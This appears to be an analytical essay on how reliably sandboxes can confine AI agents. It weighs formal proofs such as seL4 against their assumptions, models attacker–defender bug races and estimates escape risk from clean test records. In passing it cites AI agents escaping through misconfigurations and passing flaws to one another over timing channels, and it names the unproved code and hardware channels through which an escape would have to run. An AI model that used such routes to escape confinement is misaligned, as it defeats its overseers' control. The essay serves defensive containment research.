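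Experience so far supports the proofs. The seL4 project reports no functional correctness defect in its roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since the proof was finished in 2009. Even at 0.5 faults per thousand lines, we would expect five, and the chance of having none would be under 1 per cent. The project also points to CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof. By 2011, researchers had spent about six years of processor time looking for cases where CompCert produced wrong code. It was the only compiler they tested in which they found no such cases.

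### What the proofs assume

The theorems hold only if their assumptions do. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, and the most important for a sandbox are these:

| Assumption | What could be wrong |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel |
| Boot code is correct | About 1,200 lines that set up the kernel's first state |
| Hardware matches the formal model | The processor or memory behaves differently, or someone has tampered with it |
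| Caches and address translation work as expected | The unproved code manages them wrongly |
| Devices that write directly to memory behave | A device, or its driver, overwrites the kernel |
| The model contains every channel for information | Secrets leak through timing |

The unproved assembly and boot code come to about 1,540 lines. The chance that this code contains a usable bug is 0.8 per cent by the optimistic estimate and 67 per cent by the pessimistic one. A confined program can't send inputs to boot code that has already finished running, but it may benefit from a mistake that the code left behind.

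Since 2009, developers have found small defects in every class of unproved code, including the boot code and the parts that deal with hardware. They have also found defects in versions of seL4 that the proofs don't cover, such as those that use several processor cores or Intel's support for virtual machines. An owner who needs either feature may be running a kernel without the proved version's guarantee.

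The last assumption in the table is false, as seL4's developers acknowledge. Their confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information that a program could learn by timing its own operations. Spectre and the cache channel between OpenAI's agents both rely on timing. Sison (2026) explains why such channels are hard to close. The researcher Ge tested x86 and Arm processors and found that they lacked instructions to clear many of their internal stores, and that some had no way to turn off the feature involved. On those processors, no kernel, however well written, could close certain timing channels.

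The proofs also require a correct setup. If an administrator gives two supposedly isolated components write access to each other's memory, the kernel will allow the writes. For some versions, a proved program can set up the system from a written description, but somebody still has to write that description correctly. Wrong settings caused several of the real escapes by AI agents, and a proved kernel wouldn't have prevented those escapes.

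### Where verified systems fail

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several servers and have machine-checked proofs. Over more than eight months, the researchers read the code, compared the systems with one another and tested them with duplicated packets, failed disk writes and other faults.

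The researchers found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects a proved program to the operating system and network. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered, although they had searched specifically for protocol bugs, which similar unverified systems have many of.

One bug in Verdi allowed command injection, a familiar kind of attack. Its server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't check whether a client's data contained any. A client could therefore hide extra commands inside an ordinary request, and the proved code would carry them out correctly.

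IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request only once. The researchers changed seven lines to remove the server's protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include that guarantee. But an application that relied on it would still have gone wrong.

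The interfaces where these bugs occurred typically have only a few hundred lines of code. If they total about 1,000 lines across the three systems, they had 16 bugs per thousand lines, well above the average of 6. So after a proof, the remaining bugs are probably fewer but more concentrated, and an attacker who knows which parts are unproved has much less code to search.

These systems were research prototypes, and nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang rather than giving an attacker control. The bug counts are therefore weak evidence of how often a proved sandbox would fail. The bugs' locations are more informative, because IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components, had no shim bugs.

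### Proofs written by AI

Proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to microkerneldude's *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), the original seL4 proof took about 12 person-years, and the effort grows with the square of the code's size. Linux is nearly 3,000 times as large as seL4, so by that rule its proof would have needed about 100 million person-years.

AI has sharply reduced the work such proofs take. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to prove the safety of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel of 6,657 lines. The project produced 1.6 million lines of proof in 102 days, including the time to build the underlying method. The two researchers designed the overall plan and many intermediate steps, but they didn't need to read the proofs because a program called Rocq checked them.

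Their theorem starts from the bytes of the compiled kernel and a detailed model of the processor. It covers boot code, assembly, address translation and a disk controller that writes directly to memory, all of which the seL4 proofs assume to be correct. It also covers a small sandbox in which a user can run any program, however hostile. It guarantees that the program will not corrupt the kernel or modify any file except through files that were already open when it started.

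The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, or about 1.7 per thousand lines. Most bug counts are lower limits because testing misses some bugs, but this one should be nearly complete for the kinds of bug the theorem covers, since the proof could not succeed while any remained. The density falls in the middle of the usual range, which is some support for using such densities to calculate m.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich also found and fixed a bug in the official processor model, which their theorem assumes is correct. The bug shows that a widely used assumption can be wrong. The theorem doesn't yet cover leaks of information from one program to another.

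AI can now handle very difficult proofs. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris without expert help. Iris is a framework for reasoning about programs that do several things at once. Earlier AI systems had proved between 12 and 48 per cent of the theorems in easier collections. But people had already decided what the Iris lemmas should be, which is a large part of the work for a new system.

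What people choose to prove now limits the value of many proofs more than the effort of proving it does. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The method turns existing tests into proofs. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that such a proof covers only the sequence of library calls in the original test. It holds for every input to that sequence, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can call the same functions in another order.

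*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about the machine code of Signal, an encrypted messaging system. AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people must trust. Those trusted lines are nearly three times the size of seL4. A mistake in them could make the theorem weaker than its readers believe, though an attacker couldn't exploit it directly. The proofs covered a small program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

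### Who checks the checker?

If a confined AI helps to write the proofs about its own sandbox, the proof checker becomes part of the trusted base. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this is safe because the checker is a small, verified program, so getting an invalid proof past it is almost impossible. In August 2026, the developers of the proof assistant Lean published two reports on flaws in their checker, which was not verified, contrary to Kleppmann's description. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws.

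Lean's developers responded with several checkers. Claude wrote one under close supervision and proved that it can't accept a contradiction, assuming that ordinary set theory has none. Because a bug in Lean's own compiler could still make that checker fail, the developers made a second version in Rust and proved that it follows the same algorithm, so a false proof would have to get past both versions.

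Layers are useful here because the two versions rely on different compilers. The versions aren't fully independent, since both follow the same design and Lean's original checker approved the proof about that design. But an attacker would need a flaw that survived all of this and also helped it prove something false about a sandbox. The seL4 project considers a checker error much less likely to cause trouble than a wrong assumption about the hardware or the unproved code.

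### Does computability theory rule out containment?

Some writers doubt that any container could hold a sufficiently intelligent program. In *Leakproofing the Singularity*, Yampolskiy (2012) proposed a protocol for confining an AI far more intelligent than people, but expected it only to delay the harm. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) surveys what a container for such systems would need, and its concerns include software flaws, leaks through hardware and an AI that persuades its operators to do something dangerous. These concerns are reasons to expect a weakness in a particular container, but they don't show that every possible container must have one.

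Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer what looks like a proof of that stronger claim. They imagine a program called Harm that can examine any other program and its input and always answer correctly whether running it would harm people. They show that Harm can't exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
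3. The new program causes harm exactly when T finishes.
4. Harm could therefore tell us, for every program, whether it eventually finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The result is correct, but it concerns predicting what a program will do, and a sandbox can work without that prediction. A computer with no network connection keeps every program off the network, even one whose behaviour nobody can foresee. Similarly, the seL4 and xv6 theorems show that the kernel responds safely to whatever a program requests, so they hold without any analysis of the program.

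Builders can choose a sandbox design simple enough to prove secure, and reject any design they fail to prove secure. They would reject some secure designs this way, which is inconvenient but not unsafe. They don't need a single method that can decide for every possible sandbox whether it has a way out, which a theorem shows is impossible.

The theorem matters more for what the owner deliberately lets out. If a confined AI writes a program and the owner wants to run it elsewhere, no general test can determine whether it is harmful. The owner could insist on a proof of safety, but that would rule out many useful programs, and for many kinds of harm nobody knows how to write the specification. This seriously limits how useful a contained AI can be, but it doesn't let the AI escape the sandbox.

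### Proofs that no intelligence can break

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues instead that mathematical proof is the only kind of barrier that works against any opponent, because no amount of intelligence can achieve what is mathematically impossible. The paper proposes that hardware should run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets its safety rules. AI would find the proofs, and a much simpler program would check them.

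If a theorem shows that no sequence of requests can make a kernel write outside a program's memory, a superintelligence can't find such a sequence, just as it can't find an even number that is the sum of an even and an odd number. Any escape has to go through something the proof doesn't cover. The argument that smarter attackers keep finding ways out that nobody had imagined therefore needs care.

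Critics reply that attacks will come through the parts a proof doesn't cover. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can prove that a physical machine matches its description. Spectre and Rowhammer both fit this objection. A reader commenting under LWN's *Firefox* (2026) argues similarly that a proof shows that code meets its specification but not that the specification matches what people intended.

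Both sides can be right, and the disagreement then becomes one about a number. Let A be the event that at least one assumption of the proof is false, or that an attacker could make it false, as Rowhammer does by changing memory. If the theorem covers every kind of escape that the owner cares about, then for any effort and any capability,

P(E, c) ≤ P(A)

An escape without a false assumption would contradict the theorem. The chance that at least one of several assumptions fails is at most the sum of their separate chances, even if they tend to fail together, so

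P(A) ≤ a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ

where each a is the chance that one assumption fails. Suppose that an owner gives a 5 per cent chance to a wrong setting, 3 per cent to unexpected hardware behaviour, 2 per cent to a gap in the specification, 1 per cent to a bug in the unproved code and 0.1 per cent to an error in the checker. These invented figures add up to 11.1 per cent. An attacker a thousand times more capable faces the same limit. A perfect checker would lower it only to 11 per cent, while halving the chance of a wrong setting would lower it to 8.6 per cent.

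It is hard to estimate the chance that each assumption fails. The list of assumptions for seL4 is complete only because it includes a very broad one, that the hardware behaves as its model predicts. Every future discovery like Spectre falls under that assumption, and an owner in 2010 would probably have given it far too small a chance of failing. The bound doesn't rise as attackers get smarter, but a smarter attacker may reveal that an honest estimate of it was too low from the start.

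The answer also depends on the kind of escape. For timing leaks, the assumption is known to be false on common processors, so P(A) is 100 per cent and the proof gives no protection. For changes to another program's data, the proof doesn't depend on timing, so the bound can be low. An owner who also needs secrecy can run the confined program on a separate machine that holds no secrets.

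## Does finding and fixing bugs first use up the supply?

Most of the software in a sandbox comes without a proof, so its developers rely on finding bugs and fixing them before an attacker uses them. If the supply of bugs is finite, developers might eventually fix them all, leaving nothing for even a very intelligent attacker to find. But developers keep adding new code, and they may find bugs faster than they can fix them.

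### A race for each bug

Härtig and colleagues first used an urn model in which each attacker and defender searched only once. They replaced it with a race that follows one error through a series of rounds, each of which might be a day. In each round, the attackers as a group find the error with probability p, and the defenders with probability q. The defenders win only if they find it in an earlier round. A tie goes to the attackers, because a crude exploit that works on half the machines already does harm, while the defenders still have to test a fix and get users to install it.

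The defenders win in a given round if they find the error and the attackers miss it, which has probability q(1 − p). The attackers win with probability p. If nobody finds the error, the next round starts from the same position, so the defenders' overall chance of winning is

q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p)

When there are several errors, the defenders have to find and fix every one before the attacker finds it. If they have a 99 per cent chance of doing this for each of 15 errors, they have only an 86 per cent chance of doing it for all of them.

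Härtig and colleagues apply this to a program of a million lines with 15 security errors and 500 attackers. Each person on either side has a 0.002 per cent chance per round of finding a particular error. The defenders then need 17,133 people for a 60 per cent chance of finding all 15 errors first. No number of people gives them a 90 per cent chance, because even if they were certain to find every error in the first round, the attackers would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding each one in that round too. Hiding the source code might halve each attacker's chance, and 62,088 defenders would then have a 90 per cent chance of finding all the errors first.

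Härtig and colleagues conclude that perfect security is impossible unless the software has no errors or nobody attacks it, but this limit comes from the rule about ties. If the rounds were shorter, both sides' chances per round would shrink and ties would become rare. If time were continuous instead of divided into rounds, and the attackers had rate a and the defenders rate d, the defenders would win with probability d/(a + d), which approaches one as d grows. The limit therefore reflects how long the defenders take to react.

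Defenders can also search before they release the software. If they search for time H, a bug survives with probability exp(−dH), and the attackers find a surviving bug first with probability a/(a + d). In a program that never changes, speeding up both sides equally therefore helps the side that starts first. For example, if both sides find a given bug at a rate of 1 per cent a day and the defenders start 100 days early, the attackers find it first about 18 per cent of the time. If both sides become ten times as fast, this falls to about 0.002 per cent.

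### New code refills the pool

Most programs do change. Faghani describes the number of hidden vulnerabilities as a balance between additions and removals. New code and other changes increase the number. Discoveries reduce it, and so do developers who remove faulty code without knowing it is faulty.

To simplify this, suppose that bugs enter at rate h and that the defender finds each hidden bug at rate d and fixes it at once. If U bugs are hidden, the pool changes at the rate

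h − dU

The pool stays the same size when U = h/d. A larger pool shrinks because the defender finds bugs faster than new ones enter, and a smaller pool grows. If 10 usable bugs enter each year (h = 10) and the defender takes six months on average to find each one (d = 2 a year), about five are hidden at any time.

An attacker who finds each hidden bug at a much lower rate, a, makes finds at the rate

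ha/d

With a at 0.2 per cent a year, the attacker finds 0.01 bugs a year, or one a century. The risk stays the same if both sides' capability grows equally. If both become ten times as capable, for example, only half a bug is hidden on average, but the attacker finds it ten times as fast, so the rate is still 0.01 a year.

However, a more capable defender lowers the ceiling on the chance of escape. If bugs enter independently at random, the number hidden at any moment follows a Poisson distribution with mean h/d, which replaces m in the earlier formulas. In this example, making the defender ten times as capable lowers the chance that the current version has a hidden usable bug from 99 to 39 per cent. An attacker confined in that version also reaches the ceiling sooner.

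All this assumes that h stays the same. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, writes that AI-generated software is generally full of vulnerabilities, though AI models are getting better at writing secure code. If developers release five times as much code of the same quality, h and the rate at which the attacker finds bugs both rise fivefold. Fixes can introduce bugs too. If one fix in ten adds a new usable bug, the pool settles about 11 per cent higher.

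The defender must also be able to find every kind of bug that the attacker can. If d is zero for some kind, bugs of that kind accumulate as long as developers keep adding them. This is especially dangerous when the confined program is a new AI model, because the people who maintain the sandbox's components may have only older models to search with. The new model's developer can narrow the gap by having the new model attack the sandbox first, as OpenAI did with its strongest models.

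### A flood of finds, then a steady flow

When the defender in the example becomes ten times as fast, it at first finds bugs at a rate of 100 a year instead of 10. As the pool shrinks, the rate falls back to 10. Once the pool's size is stable, the defender finds bugs as fast as new ones enter, however capable it is. Faghani similarly distinguishes the temporary shock of AI draining a large pool from the lasting flow of bugs that new code produces.

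A project's bug count can therefore rise sharply and fall again without the supply running out. The level where the count settles shows how fast developers add bugs the defender can find, but not how many are still hidden.

### When fixing is slower than finding

Now suppose that each fix takes time τ to reach the sandbox after the defender finds the bug. A bug then stays usable for 1/d + τ on average, and the attacker makes finds at the rate

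ah(1/d + τ)

If both sides become k times as fast but fixes take as long as before, this becomes ah(1/d + kτ), which grows with k. The next table uses the same figures as before and compares instant fixes with fixes that take a tenth of a year, or about five weeks.

| Speed of both sides | Usable bugs, instant fixes | Chance of a find in a year, instant fixes | Usable bugs, five-week fixes | Chance of a find in a year, five-week fixes |
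|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 1.0% | 6 | 1.2% |
| 10 times | 0.5 | 1.0% | 1.5 | 3.0% |
| 100 times | 0.05 | 1.0% | 1.05 | 19% |

When the defender searches at a hundred times the original speed, it already knows of about 95 per cent of the usable bugs. However fast it searches, an average of one bug is waiting to be fixed, so the ceiling never falls below 63 per cent.

The attacker may not have to search for these bugs. Aas (2026), writing for a project that promotes memory-safe software, warns that even without the source code, attackers can compare a program before and after an update and use AI to turn the difference into an exploit. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, cite an attack on recently disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents, ran code on a victim's system in under four hours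 and compromised at least 440 installations.

Fixes also take longer when a team is busy. Cosandal and colleagues treat fixing as a queue. If vulnerabilities arrive at rate h and the team can fix them at rate μ, each one spends 1/(μ − h) on average waiting and being fixed. If a team can fix 12 a month, each vulnerability spends an average of half a month in the queue when 10 arrive per month, but two months when 11.5 arrive. If 12 or more arrive per month, the queue grows without limit.

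They also work out how to divide a fixed budget between finding and fixing, assuming speed costs the same for both. The best discovery rate equals the fixing rate minus the rate at which new vulnerabilities appear, μ − h. With 10 new vulnerabilities a month and a budget of 30, the defender should choose a discovery rate of 10 and a fixing rate of 20, which gives each vulnerability an average life of 0.2 months. A discovery rate of 18 and a fixing rate of 12 would nearly triple that average.

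Finding many old bugs at once can overwhelm even a team that normally keeps up. If AI finds 1,000 at once in a project that gets 10 new bugs a month and can fix 50, clearing the backlog takes 25 months. Faghani adds that an overloaded team gets worse at choosing which bugs to fix first.

Cosandal and colleagues find another way equal progress by attackers and defenders can fail. In their main model, each active attacker attracts others to the same vulnerability, much as OpenAI's agents passed flaws to one another. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if the attackers' growth rate is lower than both the discovery rate and the spare fixing rate. In their example, AI speeds up both sides equally, but the attackers' growth rate still overtakes the discovery rate. The model counts every exploit of a vulnerability, though, while a sandbox's owner cares mostly about the first.

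Some projects have responded by releasing fixes more often. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, has moved its stable updates to a two-week cycle, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). This shortens τ only for owners who install the updates.

### Are vulnerabilities sparse or dense?

Security experts were arguing about how many vulnerabilities software contains long before AI models could search for them. In 2014, Schneier asked in *The Atlantic* whether vulnerabilities are sparse or plentiful. Each fix leaves an attacker noticeably fewer if they are sparse, but Schneier thought it more likely that they are plentiful and the attacker can find another. That year, Dan Geer said in a speech at the Black Hat security conference that removing one vulnerability from six is a clear improvement, but removing one from 6,000 makes no detectable difference. He proposed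 that the US government buy up vulnerabilities and publish them all, which would make sense only if they were sparse.

Rescorla had been more sceptical a decade earlier, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* The records of known vulnerabilities gave little evidence that finding them reduced the number left to find. Rescorla argued that publishing a flaw may do more harm than good if attackers would probably never have found it.

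The answer determines how much a large clean-up would achieve. Aas guesses that projects with enough money and motivation could use AI to remove perhaps 95 per cent of their existing vulnerabilities by the end of 2026. The next table shows how this would change the ceiling in three cases, using the earlier optimistic estimates for Linux and Firecracker.

| Case | Usable bugs before | Ceiling before | Usable bugs after | Ceiling after |
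|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 130 | Nearly 100% | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| Middle case | 3 | 95% | 0.15 | 14% |
| Firecracker alone | 0.25 | 22% | 0.0125 | 1.2% |

The clean-up greatly changes the middle case but hardly changes the ceiling for Linux. It would still slow attackers on Linux. If all the bugs were equally hard to find, attackers would take about 20 times as long to find the first one, and longer still if the defenders had removed the easiest ones.

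The best early evidence that a pool of bugs can shrink comes from OpenBSD, an operating system known for its attention to security. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) followed its code for seven and a half years. About 62 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported in that period were already in the code at the start. Reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent, but only slowly, and their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

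OpenBSD also shows that bugs can remain undetected despite such a decline. In *The day after the zero-days*, Provos (2026) describes a bug he added to OpenBSD in November 1998 that could crash the kernel. It was present for most of the period that Ozment and Schechter studied, and went unfound for 27 years until Anthropic's Mythos found it, even though Provos had reviewed the code and the project examines its code unusually closely. Falling reports may therefore mean that people are running out of bugs they know how to find, while harder ones remain.

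Code can have few easy bugs but many hard ones. If each tenfold band of difficulty contains the same number of bugs, as Brady and colleagues suggested, fixing every bug in one band leaves just as many in the next.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same bugs?

If attackers and defenders seldom find the same bugs, a defender's fixes will seldom remove the one an attacker was about to use. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often different people find the same bug. Ablon and Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that other people find and disclose about 5.7 per cent of a private stockpile of vulnerabilities within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15 to 20 per cent had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

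RAND's figure covers secret vulnerabilities that later became public, while the other study's covers repeated discoveries of vulnerabilities that people reported to developers. Rediscovery also depends on how many people search and how similar their methods are, so neither figure necessarily applies to AI models. In DeepBinary, the test on the Windows kernel, 23 per cent of the defects compared appeared in more than one model's reports.

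Overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders find helps defenders, even when bugs are dense. Suppose a program has 1,000 bugs and an attacker will find five of them in the next year. If the defender fixes 100 at random, the attacker will almost certainly still have at least one of its five. But if both sides find the easiest bugs first, fixing 100 will probably remove all five.

AI may increase the overlap between the bugs that attackers and defenders find, because both can use the same models. Provos found the OpenBSD bug again with three other models, including GLM 5.1, whose weights anyone can download. He already knew the bug was there, so this is weaker evidence than an unprompted find. But he says checking a component costs tens to low hundreds of dollars, which both sides can often afford.

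### Firefox and Linux in 2026

Mozilla claims that Firefox's defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. If so, a steady search should eventually find fewer. Aas agrees that the number is finite for practical purposes and could in theory reach zero. But developers probably couldn't tell when it had, and any later change could add more.

Firefox's figures, which come partly from Mozilla, don't yet show whether the pool is running low.

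| Period or release | Security fixes |
|---|---|
| Typical month in 2025 | 20–30 |
| February and March 2026 | 60–70 a month |
| April 2026 | 423 |
| Release in late September 2026 | 76 |
| Firefox 159, 27 October 2026 | 167 |

The September figure comes from Antipov (2026), in *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, and the October one from Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. The last two rows cover single releases rather than months, so they can't be compared directly with April. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, also report that Firefox has released new versions more often since September, and that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory error it finds internally, where it used to group many under one number. They warn that counts of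 CVEs, the public reference numbers for vulnerabilities, are not a reliable measure of security.

*AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has found 81 bugs in Firefox since April, and that security fixes now take up 27 per cent of the team's engineering effort, up from about 10 per cent a year earlier. A new model can find bugs that the previous one missed, so the number of bugs found may stay high even while the bugs each model can find run low.

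Bugs useful for sandbox escapes were still turning up in October. According to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), Mozilla rated 108 of the 167 vulnerabilities as high severity, and at least three of those could let an attacker bypass the sandbox.

Linux developers have been fixing more vulnerabilities (CVEs) in recent releases. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026) describes a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel. Developers fixed about 500 CVEs per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, more than 1,000 from version 7.0 and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. Kroah-Hartman said these were fixed vulnerabilities, not new ones, and hinted that tools had become better at finding bugs. The chart therefore doesn't show that newer kernels are less secure.

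Yan Shoshitaishvili's team at Arizona State University found more Linux kernel bugs each time it improved its methods, according to WeLiveSecurity's account of a talk he gave. The team found about 300 with earlier GPT models, about 600 after giving the models better workflows, and about 1,000 after training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities. It compared its results with those of Claude Mythos, which had reportedly found 479. Eventually the team was finding bugs faster than it could report them with proposed fixes.

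These figures suggest that the Linux kernel is dense in vulnerabilities, at least for current AI systems. The optimistic estimate of 130 usable bugs is too low if more than about one in eight of the 1,000 flaws would help a program escape, and the share may well be higher than that. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and built 948 working exploits that raise a program's privileges. Such an exploit can often break out of a container, but only if programs in the container can reach the faulty code.

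In November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, suggested that the worst of the flood of patches may be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). This is the clearest hint of a decline, but the number of patches depends on how much people search and how quickly they write fixes, as well as on how many bugs remain. The refill model also predicts a fall after a flood, even if new bugs keep arriving at the same rate.

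None of these counts shows the rate of finds falling under constant search, and only controlled tests have come close to showing this. In DeepBinary, Grok had found almost all the bugs it could by the end of its search, but GPT-6 Sol was still finding plenty in the same code.

### Removing whole classes of bugs

Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, argues in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* that developers shouldn't fix vulnerabilities only one at a time. Many have the same cause, and changing the tools or design can remove them all and prevent new ones. Gaynor once helped a team whose program was full of SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a database request. The flaws arose because every page built these requests by joining pieces of text.

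The team wrote one function that kept commands and data apart, then switched every request to it. An automatic check rejected any new code that bypassed it. In a week or two, this fixed thousands of vulnerabilities and stopped developers from adding more of the same kind.

In the refill model, fixing individual bugs shrinks the pool, while removing a whole class of bugs also lowers h, the rate at which new bugs enter. If a class accounts for 90 per cent of new usable bugs, removing it eventually cuts both the number of usable bugs and the rate at which the attacker finds them by 90 per cent. This holds for any attacker who finds bugs in that same mix. Removing a class helps even when fixes are slow, because there are fewer bugs to fix.

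Mozilla has blocked sandbox escapes this way. Researchers had found several escapes that worked by altering prototypes in Firefox's privileged process. Prototypes are shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit behaviour. Instead of fixing each case, Mozilla froze these prototypes by default. When it later had AI models search for escapes, Mozilla found in its logs many attempts to alter prototypes, which the change had blocked.

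Gaynor acknowledges that a team with a long list of urgent bugs may feel that it has no time for larger changes. He answers that such changes are worth a slightly longer wait for individual fixes, because otherwise the list keeps refilling. By his count, six of the ten leading causes of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to have exploited in 2025 would allow larger changes of this kind. Aas expects AI to make one such change easier by helping developers rewrite old C and C++ code in safer languages such as Rust.

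Some classes of bug are hard to remove because developers don't yet recognise them. Freezing prototypes became an obvious defence only after researchers showed how to exploit them, and nobody could have prevented Spectre by design before understanding it. Provos therefore recommends limits that hold whichever bug an attacker finds, such as blocking all outgoing network connections except those on a short list. This doesn't reduce the number of bugs, but it can stop an attacker from using them to reach the internet, provided the limit can't be bypassed.

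## How can the remaining risk be estimated when no escape has been seen?

An owner who fixes bugs as they are found still has to decide whether the sandbox is safe enough to use, often when no escape is known. The absence of known escapes is some evidence of safety, but how strong it is depends on who searched, how long they searched and what they could have found.

### What a clean record rules out

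Suppose an attacker has made n independent attempts to escape and all have failed. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance that all n would fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so we can be 95 per cent confident that p is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a new operation, provided they have operated on more than 30 patients.

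After 300 failed attempts, the rule puts the chance of success below 1 per cent per attempt. That would reassure an owner who plans to allow only ten more, since the chance of at least one escape would be at most about 10 per cent. Over another 300 attempts, however, it could be as high as 95 per cent. These estimates also apply only if the new attempts resemble the old ones, because short attempts can all miss a flaw that takes longer to exploit.

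Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, came to a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and nuclear plants. They imagined an observer who knows nothing in advance about a system's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the chance that the system survives another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

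The system therefore has only an even chance of running for as long again without a failure. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of one is 9 per cent in the next 100 hours and 90 per cent in the next 9,000. Civil aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even odds of going another billion hours without a failure would require a billion failure-free hours of observation first, which is over 100,000 years.

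Prior knowledge can make up for a short test only if it is very strong. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who tests a system for 1,000 hours and wants even odds that it will survive a million more must believe in roughly those odds before the test starts. A developer's good reputation doesn't add much either. If all n earlier products from the same team met their target and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 90 per cent after eight successes.

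The observer in the first calculation rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, and so expects a failure eventually. An owner who thinks that the sandbox may have no way out can learn more from a clean test, but only about bugs that the test would probably have found. Suppose the owner initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the sandbox has one usable bug. If the tester would find such a bug at a rate of 1 per cent an hour, that chance falls to 2 per cent after 300 clean hours. At a rate of 0.01 per cent an hour, it falls only to 29 per cent.

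In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that, looking back, they would put more emphasis on this kind of uncertainty. They saw careful development as evidence that a system may have no critical faults at all, rather than that it fails at some particular low rate. They also denied having set a fixed limit on how dependable a system can be shown to be. Cheaper computing had made much longer tests possible, and the main doubt was now whether the test equipment would detect a failure. The same doubt applies to AI red teams, which attack a system on its owner's behalf. They can make thousands of attempts, but the software that scores those attempts may miss an unfamiliar kind of leak.

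### Learning from finds that turn up only once

Testers who have not escaped the sandbox have usually found something, such as crashes or bugs that break one layer. The pattern of these finds gives some information about what they have not yet found.

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is a new bug is the number of bugs seen exactly once divided by the number of finds, including repeats. If a red team has reported 50 finds, and 20 of them are bugs it has seen only once, that chance is about 40 per cent. Each of those 20 would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 49 finds, and none of the other 30 would. A find picked at random from the 50 therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being new in this sense, and the next find has about the same chance. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the method while breaking the German Enigma cipher, and The Fuzzing Book's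 *When To Stop Fuzzing* retells the story for software testers.

The formula can't be used when nothing has been found. Marcel Böhme got around this for fuzzing in *STADS* (2018) by treating testing like a biologist's search for new species. Each input is a sample, and each piece of code it runs is a species. If a fuzzer has run a million inputs and 20 pieces of code have each run only once, the chance that the next input reaches new code should be at most about 20 in a million. Böhme uses this as an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new bug. In practice, the limit relies on bugs being in code the fuzzer hasn't reached yet, so it can fail for a bug in code that earlier inputs ran without triggering it.

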